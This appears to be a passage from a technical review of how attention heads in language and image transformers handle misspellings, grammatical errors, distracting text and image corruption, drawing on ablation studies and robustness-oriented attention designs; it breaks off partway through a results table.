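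Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, show in more detail how such heads operate on correctly spelt words. They cut words into unusual pieces, such as "po / or" and "err / or", and paired those that ended in the same piece. Llama 2 7B reconstructed "poor" well and "error" badly. The researchers then copied the output of the second-layer attention heads at "or" from the run on "poor" into the run on "error". This moved the final vector for "error" towards that for "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, the copying closed 53% of the distance on average, and three heads together accounted for 39%.

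The effect was largely specific to joining the pieces of a split word. In a version of the test that also suited ordinary phrases, copying the attention output closed 51% of the distance for split words and only 6% for pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". When two words shared their first piece rather than their last, as in "folder" and "food", copying the attention output did almost nothing, while copying the MLP output in the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore carries a signal from the first piece to the last, and the MLP combines it with the last piece. Busigin and Pinter found the same pattern in twelve models. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) likewise concludes that MLPs are central to rebuilding a word.

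The signal travelled almost entirely in the value vectors of the first piece, and copying the heads' attention patterns from one run to the other had a negligible effect. These heads evidently attend in much the same way whatever the pieces are, but pick up different information. A search for typo heads that uses a score such as Δh, which depends only on attention weights, could therefore miss a head like this, however important it was.

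Busigin and Pinter did not measure how focused the heads are. They suggest, but did not test, that models with built-in relative position information can attend sharply from one piece to the piece before. In words of three or more pieces, the signal passes from piece to piece over several layers, so a chain of short-range heads can carry it. The pieces in between also partly compensate for one another, which is another reason to expect that disabling a single head will have little effect.

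Researchers can also look for such heads in a model's weights. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) computes which vocabulary tokens each first-layer head in GPT-2 would attend to most, for instance whether "iens" would attend to "sap" to make "sapiens". Heads that mostly match a token with itself are poor candidates, and the paper considers heads with more dispersed patterns more likely ones. These patterns are dispersed across the whole vocabulary, so such a head could still put nearly all its attention on one token in a given text.

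### Grammatical errors in translation

A spelling mistake usually splits a word into pieces that the model can join, but a grammatical error often doesn't. If someone writes "a" for "the", the wrong word is still an ordinary token, and only the rest of the sentence shows that it is wrong. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, studied this kind of error in four translation models. They put one wrong article, preposition or noun number into each sentence and tracked the wrong word's representation through the encoder.

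They define a "robustness head" as one that moves a misspelt word's vector towards the correct word's. They disabled the heads in each layer one at a time and measured the distance between the two sets of vectors over the whole test set. In each layer, they chose the head whose absence left the largest distance as the robustness head. Some head will always rank first, so this method cannot show that a layer has a head specialised in repair. The researchers also did not report how disabling robustness heads affected the translations.

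These heads attended to grammatically relevant words. For wrong articles in English, they attended mainly to adjectives and nouns, which help decide between "a" and "an". For wrong noun numbers they attended to adjectives and determiners (words such as "these"), and for wrong prepositions mainly to verbs, nouns and determiners. When the noun number was wrong, they gave determiners more attention in French, where the article shows whether a noun is plural, than in English. The study did not measure how widely the heads spread their attention, but favouring particular kinds of words means that their attention was selective and not a perfectly even average over the context.

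The researchers also fine-tuned the encoders on sentences with errors. Before fine-tuning, one error lowered the quality of English–Spanish translations by 0.66 to 1.36 points on COMET, an automatic metric on which these models scored about 76 to 79. After fine-tuning, the loss was 0.01 to 0.29 points for the type of error used in training, compared with 0.60 to 1.07 points after fine-tuning on clean sentences. The models trained on errors translated clean text no worse than the original models did.

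In most cases, the encoder's vectors for wrong words became almost identical to those for the correct words. A simple classifier could still find the errors from the vectors in early layers, but this became harder in deeper layers, which is consistent with the model having corrected them by then. After training on noise, the robustness heads attended to much the same kinds of words as before. In the NLLB model, for example, their average attention to nouns after a wrong article rose only from 0.052 to 0.055. Training on noise seems to have improved how the models use their existing attention patterns, without widening or narrowing those patterns.

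Issam and colleagues also argue that fine-tuned models rely more on robustness heads. They compared these heads with the "influential" ones, whose removal moves the wrong word's vector furthest from its original position. After training on errors, the two were more often the same head, especially in deep layers. But this would happen even if no head had changed its role. Once the wrong word's vector is almost identical to the correct word's, removing a head leaves it almost as far from the correct word's vector as from its own original position, so the two rankings will usually put the same head first.

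### Why the studies disagree

The different controls probably explain more of the disagreement than the different tasks. A head that joins pieces of words has to do so on Tsuji and colleagues' split inputs as well as on the misspelt ones, so its contribution largely cancels out of Δh. Their method would therefore tend to miss a head such as L0H3, which may be important for typos because typos break words into pieces. *Word Form Matters* compares broken words with whole ones, so it would find that head even if it had nothing to do with spelling.

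The studies also measured attention from different tokens. *Word Form Matters* used only the last piece of the damaged word, while Tsuji and colleagues used every token in the prompt, including the later ones, where the model has to work out the answer from the whole definition. Neither study rules out that a model joins "you" and "neg" with short-range heads in the early layers and then, at later tokens, spreads its attention more widely because the joined word is still a poor match for "young".

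A head can also spread its attention more widely without attending to the surrounding context. Suppose a head at "neg" divides its attention evenly between "you" and "neg", but attends only to "oung" when the word is spelt correctly. The typo makes the head more diffuse, which would lower its Δh, but all its attention is still inside the misspelt word. It would count as a typo head with wide attention in one study and as a form-sensitive head in the other.

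The type of error matters less between these two studies than it does for the grammatical errors. An inserted letter leaves all the original letters in order, and scrambling leaves them all in the word, so the spelling usually identifies the word in both. With the grammatical errors, the wrong word contains little or no trace of the right one, so the model has to use the neighbouring words. Translation encoders can also use the words that follow, which the other models cannot do when they process the damaged word.

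The heads a model needs may well depend on how much context it has, but the evidence is weak. In the Llama-3.2-1B experiment, several heads mattered in full sentences and only L0H3 mattered for isolated words, as one would expect if the other heads supply information from the context. However, the isolated-word test also used a different measure of success, and the experimenter thought that the measure used for full sentences had picked up other effects. A cleaner test would use the same measure throughout and disable the joining heads and the typo heads in the same model, on misspellings that can be resolved from the letters and on others that can be resolved only from the context.

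## What happens on other kinds of corrupted text when each kind of head is removed?

For corruption other than misspellings, the effect of removing a head depends largely on what the corruption leaves intact. A few small experiments suggest that wide attention hurts when many tokens are damaged and may help when the tokens are correct but out of order. In the larger experiments, which use irrelevant text, models depend on a few long-range heads that pick out the relevant passage, and they often do better when certain other heads are kept from attending to the irrelevant text. These results answer the question only in part, because no study compares equal numbers of focused and diffuse heads on the same corrupted text.

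### Replaced characters, replaced tokens and shuffled text

emilyzfliu applied three corruptions to one model, GPT-2 small, on Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens. The first replaced tokens at random, the second replaced characters at random, and the third shuffled the tokens within one continuous stretch. At each strength of corruption, emilyzfliu measured every head's average entropy, then fitted a straight line through the results. A positive slope means that the head's attention widens as the text gets worse, and a negative slope means that it narrows.

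For each corruption, emilyzfliu then disabled the heads with the steepest slopes, one at a time, and counted how many edits it took to turn the model's continuation of the damaged text into its continuation of the clean text. If disabling a head lowered this count, the head had been passing the damage on, and if the count rose, the head had been limiting it.

| Corruption | Usual change in attention | Effect of disabling the selected heads |
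|---|---|---|
| Replaced tokens | Wider in some heads, narrower in others | Almost none |
| Replaced characters | Narrower | The gap shrank clearly for two heads, L11H11 and L11H7 |
| Shuffled tokens | Wider | The gap mostly grew, and for two heads by more than 0.15% |

L11H11's attention widened under character noise, unlike that of most heads. Disabling L9H2, whose attention narrowed, had the opposite effect from disabling L11H11. It made the output slightly worse, though by less than the 0.15% that emilyzfliu treats as neutral.

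Attention narrowed under character noise, which seems to contradict Tsuji and colleagues' finding that typos widen it. The amount of damage might explain the difference. Tsuji and colleagues inserted between one and 16 letters, whereas the highest noise rate here replaces half of all characters and leaves only about 3% of five-letter words intact. With so few readable words, heads may concentrate on the tokens that survive, as emilyzfliu suggests. Extra tokens do not explain the narrowing, because emilyzfliu did not normalise the entropy, so a longer text would have raised it.

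The ablation results are consistent with how averaging works. When 30% of characters are corrupted, about 83% of five-letter words have at least one wrong character, so most of head B's even average comes from corrupted words, and the model could well do better without it. Shuffling keeps the same tokens, so an even average over the passage hardly changes and may be one of the few signals the model can still use.

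But the study gives this explanation only weak support. Its labels, "diffuse" and "sink", describe the direction in which a head's entropy moved, not how widely the head attends. A head whose normalised entropy rose from 0.2 to 0.3 would count as diffuse, and one whose entropy fell from 0.9 to 0.8 would count as a sink. A head like B, which spreads its attention evenly whatever the text, has a slope near zero, so it would not have been selected. The experiment also tested few heads. It did not disable them on clean text, so the results may not be specific to corruption. Edit distance is also noisy, because one changed word early in a continuation can change everything after it.

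The two strongest heads are both in layer 11, GPT-2's last (counting from 0), so no later head can make up for their loss. Removing heads in earlier layers may have had smaller effects partly because of self-repair.

### Damaged number sequences

Garg and Beck tested whole groups of heads in a transformer with ten layers of eight heads and no MLPs, a model simple enough to rule out help from other components. They trained it only on undamaged number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and it continued 99.9% of new ones correctly. They then replaced 10%, 30% or 50% of the numbers with zeros, always keeping the last one, and checked whether the model still gave the right next number.

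Each test disabled four, six or all eight heads in a single layer by making their attention uniform. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ten layers.

| Heads made uniform in one layer | 10% of numbers replaced | 30% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 67.0 | 22.6 |
| Four | 95.0 | 68.3 | 18.9 |
| Six | 93.9 | 65.3 | 20.0 |
| All eight | 95.3 | 65.0 | 22.5 |

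Accuracy barely changed, and disabling more heads did not consistently lower it further. Disabling four heads at the highest corruption rate caused the largest drop, 3.7 points, or about a sixth of the accuracy left at that rate. But disabling all eight heads at the same rate lowered it by only 0.1 points.

An average over layers could hide one important layer, more easily at some rates than at others. At 10%, a layer whose loss made the model fail completely would have lowered the average by about 9.5 points, and no drop near that size occurred. At 30%, the two-point fall when all eight heads were removed could mean a fall of two points in every layer or 20 points in one. The published standard deviations do not show how much the layers differed, because they match what a list of right and wrong answers gives at each level of accuracy (for instance, 21.2 points when 95.3% are right).

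This ablation barely changes a head that is already diffuse, so the experiment tests only whether the model needs a layer's selective attention. Accuracy would stay near the baseline if the model could do without the layer's focused heads, or if the layer had none. Garg and Beck did not report how widely the heads attend. But a model with no MLPs can hardly continue a sequence without selecting numbers in some layer, so at least some layers probably had focused heads whose work other layers could do.

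The task makes such substitution easy because the model can get the step from any pair of neighbouring numbers in a sequence like 2, 4, 6, 8, whereas a sentence often states a fact only once. Garg and Beck did not repeat the head ablation in the five pretrained language models they also studied.

They take the result to suggest that repair draws on information built up in the residual stream over many layers, not on any single specialised head. This is part of their two-phase account of repair. They used activation patching to replace the vectors at some positions of a damaged sequence with those from the clean run, then measured how much the score for the right answer changed. In the first layer, replacing the vector at a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of replacing one at an undamaged position. By layers 3 and 4 the undamaged positions had the larger effect, and near the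 last layer almost all of the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. Pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same order, but the change happened at different depths for different tasks.

Both ends of this pattern follow from how a transformer works. Before any head has acted, an undamaged position holds the same vector in both runs, so replacing it changes nothing. After the last layer, only the vector at the final position affects the prediction. The experiment shows that the change happens about a third of the way through the ten layers. By then heads must have carried most of the relevant information away from the damaged positions, but the method does not show whether those heads were focused or diffuse. The method also measures how much clean vectors would change the answer, which reflects damage as much as repair.

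### Sentences with added or changed words

A focused head can fail just because its target has moved. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that disambiguate nouns. In "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", for example, the adjective shows whether the lamb is food or an animal. They measured how much each head attended from the noun to the word that settles its meaning, in two Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million parameters.

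In the smaller model, head 2 of layer 3 gave that word an average weight of 0.76, which makes it about as focused as a real head is likely to be. The researchers then inserted a phrase with little meaning, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 2 now attended mainly to "of", so it had apparently been attending to whatever word came just before the noun. Head 1 of the same layer looks similar on the original sentences, but it kept attending to "friendly", so it relies at least partly on content.

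A second alteration used a clue from another part of speech, such as the verb in "He swung the bat". Almost none of the smaller model's heads that attended to adjective clues also attended to verb or noun clues. The larger model had several heads that attended to the clue in all these versions and when the extra words came in between.

To test whether the models need these heads, Rivière and Trott set the heads' query and key matrices to zero. The attention scores then no longer depend on the text, so attention becomes roughly uniform, much as in the experiment with number sequences. They scored each model by how well the distance between its vectors for a noun in two sentences predicts people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. In the smaller model, disabling heads 1 and 2 lowered the score, as a percentage of the intact model's score, by 21 points more than disabling other heads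 in the same layer. In the larger model, disabling the six most consistent heads had a tiny effect on average and no effect in the layer that predicted the ratings best.

The researchers ran these ablations only on the original sentences, because they had ratings only for those. The study therefore shows that some focused heads keep their target when a sentence changes, and that a very small model needs its focused heads on unaltered text. It did not test whether head 1 keeps the meaning of "friendly sort of lamb" right. The larger model has 384 heads, so its weak result may reflect redundancy among them.

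### Irrelevant text and the heads that find the answer

Irrelevant text leaves every useful word intact, so the model's difficulty is to choose what to read. Much of the research concerns retrieval heads, which Wenhao Wu and colleagues described in 2024. They hid a short statement, the "needle", in a long unrelated text, the "haystack", and asked the model about it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains their rule. A head counts as retrieving a token if the model is generating that token and the head gives it more weight than any other. A head's retrieval score, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) defines it, is

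retrieval score = (needle tokens the head copies) / (all needle tokens)

A head that copies four tokens of a five-token needle scores 0.8, and heads above a chosen threshold count as retrieval heads.

Retrieval heads are long-range because the needle can be thousands of tokens away. They are focused in that they single out the right token, but the score depends only on which weight is largest, not on how large it is. In a long text, a head could qualify with a weight of 0.05 on the needle if every other weight was smaller. Retrieval heads are probably closer to head A than to head B, but the score does not prove it.

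Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, hid a random five-character code in passages from old books. In OLMo-2-7B, masking the 87 retrieval heads, about 8.5% of its heads, lowered the share of codes the model found from 100% to 0%. Masking 87 random heads changed nothing, and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same contrast.

Bayram also tried disabling only part of each retrieval head. These models encode position by rotating pairs of entries in each query and key at different speeds, and the slow rotations are the ones that distinguish positions far apart. Zeroing the 32 slowest-rotating of the 128 entries in the retrieval heads cut recall to 18%, while zeroing 32 random entries left it at 98%. Zeroing the 32 slowest in other heads in the same layers had no effect.

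When the answer does not appear word for word in the needle, the largest attention weight is a poor guide to which heads matter. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) used questions that require an inference. For instance, the needle might link a person called Yuki to the Eiffel Tower without using any words from the question. They scored each head by how much its output from the needle supports the right answer. They then replaced the queries of the highest-scoring heads with a fixed average, so those heads could no longer adapt their attention to the question.

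In Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads chosen this way lowered the model's score from 0.401 to 0. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the older copying rule lowered it to 0.292, and disabling random heads left it near the baseline. When heads were chosen by a version of the new method that used only attention weights, the score fell to 0.148. Attention to the needle therefore helps identify the important heads, but what they copy also matters. Results varied by model. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling the heads chosen by attention alone did more damage than disabling those chosen by the full method.

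Removing the same 50 heads also lowered accuracy on two other tests with distracting text. Accuracy fell from 55% to 8% on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages, and from 62% to 20% on BABILong, which scatters facts through long texts. Removing random heads instead changed these scores by at most five points. The model could still do sums and recall well-known facts without the 50 heads, so removing them had not broken the model altogether.

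In another control, which separates reading the needle from supporting the answer in general, Gema and colleagues disabled the heads whose support for the right answer came mainly from the rest of the text. Performance stayed close to the baseline, so the model did not need these heads for this task.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of counting in long texts, uses a stricter random control. It compares each selected set of heads with three random sets that match its number of heads in every layer.

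These results show that models need retrieval heads to find a fact, but not that the heads protect against irrelevant text. The missing test is whether a model without its retrieval heads can still read a code from a one-sentence text. If it also failed there, the corruption-specific effect would be zero, however large the loss on long texts.

*Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) gave models several documents, only one of which contained the answer, and identified the heads that did most to extract information from that document. Increasing these heads' attention to the relevant document, rather than removing the heads, reduced distraction. This suggests that selective attention helps when irrelevant text is present, at least in heads that already attend to the relevant passage.

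### Heads that let irrelevant text in

Some heads make distraction worse. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found an effect they call contextual entrainment, in which language models raise the score of any token that has appeared earlier in the text, even a random one. For instance, given "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", a model asked for the capital of Nigeria gives "Moscow" and "Berlin" higher scores than it otherwise would.

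They searched Llama-3.1-8B for a small set of heads whose removal would weaken this pull. For questions about capitals, they found a set of 36 out of the model's 1,024 heads. The table shows the right answer's average lead over the distracting one in logits, the scores a model turns into probabilities.

| Heads disabled | No distracting text | Distracting text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.76 | 7.69 |
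| 36 entrainment heads | 11.62 | 13.20 |

Disabling the heads widened the right answer's lead by 5.51 with distracting text and by only 0.86 without it, so most of the benefit was specific to the corruption. The distracting word's average rank among possible answers fell from about 38th to 1,290th. The right answer ranked first in every condition, so for this kind of question, disabling the heads weakened the distraction's influence without changing the model's answer.

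The 36 heads were also specific to questions about capitals. Other kinds of question gave sets of 30 to 110 heads, with some overlap, and *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines which components the sets share. Disabling the 36 heads had little effect on other tasks; accuracy on a spelling-correction test, for instance, fell by 0.6 to 3 points.

Kukreja and colleagues selected heads by the harm they seem to do. They multiplied each head's attention to the irrelevant text by the drop in that head's direct support for the right answer, and called the top scorers intrusion heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 was among the 36 heads that Niu and colleagues identified, so two reasonable definitions of a distracting head can pick out different heads.

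Before irrelevant text is added, intrusion heads attend mostly to the question and to the marker at the start, which is the usual attention sink. A short irrelevant sentence drew between 0.09 and 0.25 of their attention, and in two of the five models nearly all of this came from the sink. Support for the right answer fell mainly because the heads contributed less from the question, while the words of the irrelevant sentence did little to oppose that answer directly.

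The study's most useful comparison is between intrusion heads and retrieval heads. For each model, the researchers took the top 20 heads of each kind and dropped those on both lists, which left 14 to 17 of each. They then blocked the remaining heads from reading the text before the question. The random sets matched the intrusion heads in number and distribution over layers. The next table shows the published changes in the right answer's logit, averaged over the five models.

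| Heads blocked | Helpful text | Short irrelevant text | Long irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval heads | −0.30 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Intrusion heads | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| Random heads | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Retrieval heads mattered most when the text was helpful. When it was irrelevant, blocking them made almost no difference, and the small effect favoured the right answer. This is the best evidence that retrieval heads help a model use relevant text but do not protect it from irrelevant text. These results are averages, and individual models varied. In Qwen2.5-7B, blocking the intrusion heads lowered the right answer's logit even with irrelevant text. In Pythia-6.9B, blocking the intrusion heads did more harm with helpful text than blocking the retrieval heads did.

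The gains look small compared with the drop of 0.5 to 1.9 that the long text had caused in the right answer's logit. Accuracy on harder tasks improved much more. On four sets of mathematics, medical and general questions with added distractions, blocking about ten intrusion heads recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to the distractions. This average depends somewhat on which conditions are included, and the study reports both 63% and 45% for the medical questions. Blocking the top 20 heads, some of which also serve as retrieval heads, recovered only about 30%.

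A separate test used better-matched controls. It kept a long irrelevant text in the input but replaced the outputs of 20 intrusion heads with those they would have produced without it. This recovered 23% to 74% of the lost logit. Doing the same to 20 other heads from the same layers recovered 5% to 7%, and to heads with similar scores, 6% to 14%.

Blocking a head from attending to earlier text is safe only if that text is useless. When Kukreja and colleagues put helpful and irrelevant text in the same input and blocked both, the right answer became less likely in three of the five models.

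Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, show that a gain in robustness can be misleading. They added a sentence to medical questions that hinted at a wrong answer without changing the right one. In one example, a remark about a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers led a model to choose "teardrop cells". Across four models, masking heads that earlier research had linked to distraction raised accuracy from 40.8% to 58.8%. But when the added sentence hinted at the right answer, the same masking lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 32.9%.

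The masked models avoided whichever option the sentence pointed to, whereas a model that ignored the sentence would score the same in both cases. When the researchers blocked all attention to the sentence and left every head working, accuracy was 64.4% and 65.0%, close to its level without the sentence. The method of choosing heads may partly explain this avoidance. The search that Niu and colleagues use rewards any set of heads that pushes the distracting word further down, even past the level a model would reach without the distraction.

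There is little evidence on whether the heads that let irrelevant text in are diffuse, because neither Niu and colleagues nor Kukreja and colleagues selected heads by spread. Kukreja and colleagues do describe "diffuse parroting", in which a head copies several irrelevant words at once, and found signs of it in two to seven of the ten copying heads they examined in each model. But blocking eight copying heads from the irrelevant text changed the right answer's logit by no more than about 0.1, and by almost nothing in four of the five models. There is therefore no sign that diffuse copying causes most of the harm.

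### The results by type of corruption

The table leaves out misspellings. "Strength" refers to how well each result shows what the removed heads contribute on corrupted text.

| Corruption | Heads removed | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced characters | L11H11, a head whose attention widens | Output closer to the clean one (emilyzfliu) | Weak: one head, no random heads |
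| Replaced tokens | Single heads whose spread changes most | Almost none (emilyzfliu) | Weak: few heads, no random heads |
| Shuffled tokens | Single heads whose spread changes most | Output mostly further from the clean one (emilyzfliu) | Weak: only two heads outside the neutral band |
| Zeros in number sequences | Selective attention in half or more of one layer's heads | Little change (Garg and Beck) | Moderate for single layers of one small model; says nothing about diffuse heads |
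| Added or changed words | Focused heads that read the clue to a noun's meaning | Tested only on unaltered sentences: clear loss in a tiny model, almost none in a larger one (Rivière and Trott) | None on altered sentences |
| Long unrelated text around a fact | Retrieval heads, long-range and probably focused | Near-total failure to find the fact (Bayram; Gema and colleagues) | Strong that models need them to find the fact; weak that the loss is specific to distraction |
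| Irrelevant text before a question | Retrieval heads, blocked from that text | Almost none (Kukreja and colleagues) | Fairly strong: five models, matched random heads |
| Irrelevant text before a question | Intrusion heads, spread unknown | Partial recovery in most models (Kukreja and colleagues) | Fairly strong for these heads; weak for either kind of spread |
| False statement before a question | Entrainment heads, spread unknown | Weaker pull towards the distracting word (Niu and colleagues) | Moderate: one model, and the top answer was already right |
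| Misleading sentence in a medical question | Heads linked to distraction, spread unknown | Higher accuracy, but much lower when the hint is right (Hong and colleagues) | Strong that the masked models do not simply ignore the sentence |

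## Does training or designing a model for wider attention make it more robust?

Several methods that widen or rearrange attention have made image models somewhat more robust, but no experiment shows that the extra width is the reason. The same methods also change how far heads attend and how much their targets overlap. Methods that deliberately sharpen attention have also had good results. There is less evidence for text, because researchers have tested most of the relevant designs mainly on undamaged text.

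Training studies change attention early enough for the rest of the model to adapt, whereas an ablation usually changes a finished model, whose later layers then get inputs unlike those they had in training. When Li, Tai and colleagues fixed the attention of some heads, the harm was far smaller if the model then trained further. Training studies therefore show what kind of attention a robust model can have, but not what a particular head contributes to an existing model.

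### Restricting attention to nearby patches

The early tests on image models limited how far attention could reach rather than how widely it was spread. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) blocked attention between patches more than a certain distance apart. They did this only after training and scored the models on undamaged images, so the test is closer to an ablation. Accuracy fell gradually as the limit tightened. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen pairs usually did more harm, except in a large model trained on relatively few images. Since both methods leave the same number of connections, the short-range ones must matter more on average. This agrees with the ablations in video models, where losing the most local heads was especially harmful.

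In *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021) trained DeiT-Ti, a small image classifier, with each patch restricted to attending to patches in its own window. They tested it on sketches, on images altered by two kinds of deliberate attack, and on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five strengths. The usual score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, which compares a model's errors with those of an older network, AlexNet, and is better when lower.

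| Test | Unrestricted attention | Local windows |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 72.2 | 69.1 |
| Accuracy on sketches (%) | 20.3 | 16.6 |
| Accuracy under a one-step attack (%) | 22.3 | 21.0 |
| Accuracy under a multi-step attack (%) | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C | 71.1 | 76.9 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that local windows may harm robustness, partly by cutting long-range connections. But most of the harm also appears on clean images. With local windows, the model lost 3.1 points of accuracy on clean images and 3.7 on sketches. In relative terms, its error on clean images grew by 11%, from 27.8% to 30.9%, while its corruption error grew by 8%. Under the stronger attack, the model did better with local windows than without them.

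Windows also limit how widely a head can spread its attention, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shorter distances from that of narrower attention. If a window held 49 of an image's 196 patches, for example, no head could have a normalised entropy above 0.74.

Short-range information helped when added to unrestricted attention. Mao and colleagues added a convolution to the MLPs, which mixed each patch with its neighbours. Clean accuracy rose to 73.9% and accuracy under the one-step attack to 31.9%, while corruption error fell to 65.0. Increasing the number of heads from one to eight, with the model's total width unchanged, lowered corruption error from 79.5 to 67.7 and raised clean accuracy from 69.0% to 73.9%. Twelve heads did slightly worse than eight. Mao and colleagues think that a suitable number of heads gives the model more varied information, though part of the gain on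 corrupted images reflects a model that is more accurate overall.

Swin, a well-known design with local windows, is only weak evidence that windows make models less robust. Its smallest version has higher clean accuracy than the similar-sized DeiT-S (81.2% against 79.9%) but also a higher corruption error (62.0 against 54.6). The windows may not be the cause of the higher error, because Swin also processes images at high resolution in its early layers, and Mao and colleagues found in a separate test that extra high-resolution layers made models less robust.

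### When every patch attends to the same few

The best-known attempt to make models more robust by widening attention is Guo, Stutz and Schiele's *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023). They found that in several image models each patch attended to very few others, and nearly all patches attended to the same ones. Adding noise to a picture could completely change which patches received the attention. They call this "token overfocusing", and they tried to reduce it in two ways.

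The first is pooling, which replaces each patch's vector with a mixture of several versions of that vector before a layer computes attention. One version is the original vector, and the others are averages over neighbouring patches at wider and wider spacing. A small added network sets the mixture separately for each patch. Four versions worked best.

Pooling provides averaging even if the heads stay focused. If each vector becomes an even average of nine patches with independent errors, the errors shrink to a third before attention is applied, so even a head like A, with 91% of its weight in one place, receives a cleaner value. Guo and colleagues saw the attention weights spread to the surroundings of important patches, but the models could have benefited from pooling without that spread.

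Their results by type of damage fit this explanation. With pooling alone, the error score for Gaussian noise, which disturbs each pixel separately, fell from 40.1 to 36.0. The score rose from 51.6 to 52.7 for defocus blur, and from 64.0 to 65.1 for frosted-glass blur. Blur spreads the same error over neighbouring patches, so averaging them does not remove it.

The second method is an extra penalty during training, the attention diversification loss. For each patch, it discards very small attention weights and compares the rest with the average weights of all patches in the layer:

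loss = average over patches and layers of cos(aᵢ, ā)

Here aᵢ holds the remaining weights of patch i, and ā is their average over all patches. The cosine is high when a patch attends to the same places as the others. The loss is 1 if all the patches put their full weight on one shared patch, and about 0.07 if each of 196 patches attends only to itself.

But the loss is also 1 when every patch spreads its attention evenly over the whole image, if the threshold keeps those weights, so a layer made only of heads like B would get the worst possible score. The penalty therefore discourages shared targets, whether or not the attention is wide.

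The trained models show this too. With the penalty alone, patches attended largely to themselves. When pooling was added, they also attended to their immediate neighbours. In the last layer of the model with both methods, two heads attended locally in this way and six attended across the whole image. The average similarity between heads fell from 0.63 to 0.27.

The table gives the results for FAN-B-Hybrid, which was among the most robust image models at the time.

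| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.9 | 46.1 |
| With fixed 3 × 3 averaging | 83.6 | 45.6 |
| With adaptive pooling | 84.3 | 44.9 |
| With the diversification loss | 84.0 | 44.4 |
| With adaptive pooling and the loss | 84.3 | 43.7 |

Fixed averaging made the model slightly worse on clean images and slightly better on damaged ones, so its benefit was specific to corruption. The benefit of the diversification loss was nearly as specific. In RVT-B, a second model, the loss left clean accuracy at 82.6% and lowered corruption error from 46.8 to 45.2. Together, the two methods lowered corruption error by 1.9 to 2.5 in four architectures. These gains are modest but fairly consistent, and a general improvement in accuracy doesn't fully explain them.

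Guo and colleagues also report that attention changed less when they added noise to the images. This is weaker evidence, because a patch that always attends mainly to itself will have stable attention weights even if noise has ruined its content.

### A follow-up without a gain in robustness

"Overfocusing" can refer to how sharply each patch attends or to how much the patches' targets overlap. To separate the two, Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, trained small image models to copy a teacher model's attention weights while learning everything else from scratch, then added Guo and colleagues' loss at four strengths. As the loss got stronger, the overlap fell steadily, eventually closing half the gap with models fine-tuned from the teacher, while the sharpness of each patch's attention stayed the same. Robustness did not detectably change in either of two comparisons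 at matched clean accuracy.

This counts against the idea that lower overlap is enough for robustness, but it doesn't refute the earlier result. Ponnock's main tests used natural changes, such as sketches and paintings, rather than noise or blur. The models were also trained to copy the teacher's attention, which may have limited how they could adapt. Ponnock applied the loss to each head separately, whereas Guo and colleagues' published code averages the heads first. Finally, a single comparison was uncertain by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and the loss had raised FAN-B-Hybrid's accuracy on paintings and other renditions by only 1.5 points.

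The study also gives broader evidence that robustness does not come from attention weights. The students matched their teacher's attention almost perfectly, on average 97 times more closely than models fine-tuned from the teacher's own weights. But they were less robust than the fine-tuned models when a rule based on clean accuracy ended their training. With the full training schedule, the gap almost closed in two of three runs, although the students' attention hardly changed. Something else must have improved, and Ponnock suggests that it was the features the students extract from the patches.

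In 15 runs of models trained to copy the teacher, the share of accuracy the models kept when the image type changed had a correlation of 0.978 with training length. Training length can therefore distort comparisons between types of attention.

### Doubly stochastic attention

Another way to prevent patches from sharing a target is to build the limit into the attention formula. In ordinary attention, the weights each token gives out sum to 1, but the total a token receives can be anything from 0 to the number of tokens. In doubly stochastic attention, the weights each token receives must also sum to 1. Sinkhorn's algorithm achieves this by rescaling the rows and columns of the weight matrix in turn until both sets of sums are close to 1.

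Suppose three tokens each put 0.8 of their attention on token 1 and 0.1 on each of the other two. Token 1 receives 2.4 in total and the others 0.3 each. Dividing every column by its total makes all nine weights 1/3, so attention that was focused becomes completely diffuse. But if each token puts its 0.8 on a different token, the columns already sum to 1 and nothing changes.

The constraint thus allows tokens to focus narrowly as long as their targets differ, but it rules out an attention sink that receives most of the attention from every token. In the theory of Yudin and colleagues, errors in the values affect a head's output most when all tokens attend to the same one, and the constraint keeps the head's sensitivity to these errors at its minimum of 1. In practice, the constraint often makes attention wider. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) shows an example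 from an image model in which ordinary attention is concentrated on a few tokens and doubly stochastic attention is spread more evenly.

*Your Attention Matters* (Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares five types of attention in image models trained on clean or artificially foggy pictures, and concludes that the doubly stochastic type is the most robust. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for this type and for ordinary attention.

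| Data set | Attention | Clean | Fog in test images only | Fog in training and test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 88.6 | 67.0 | 81.5 |
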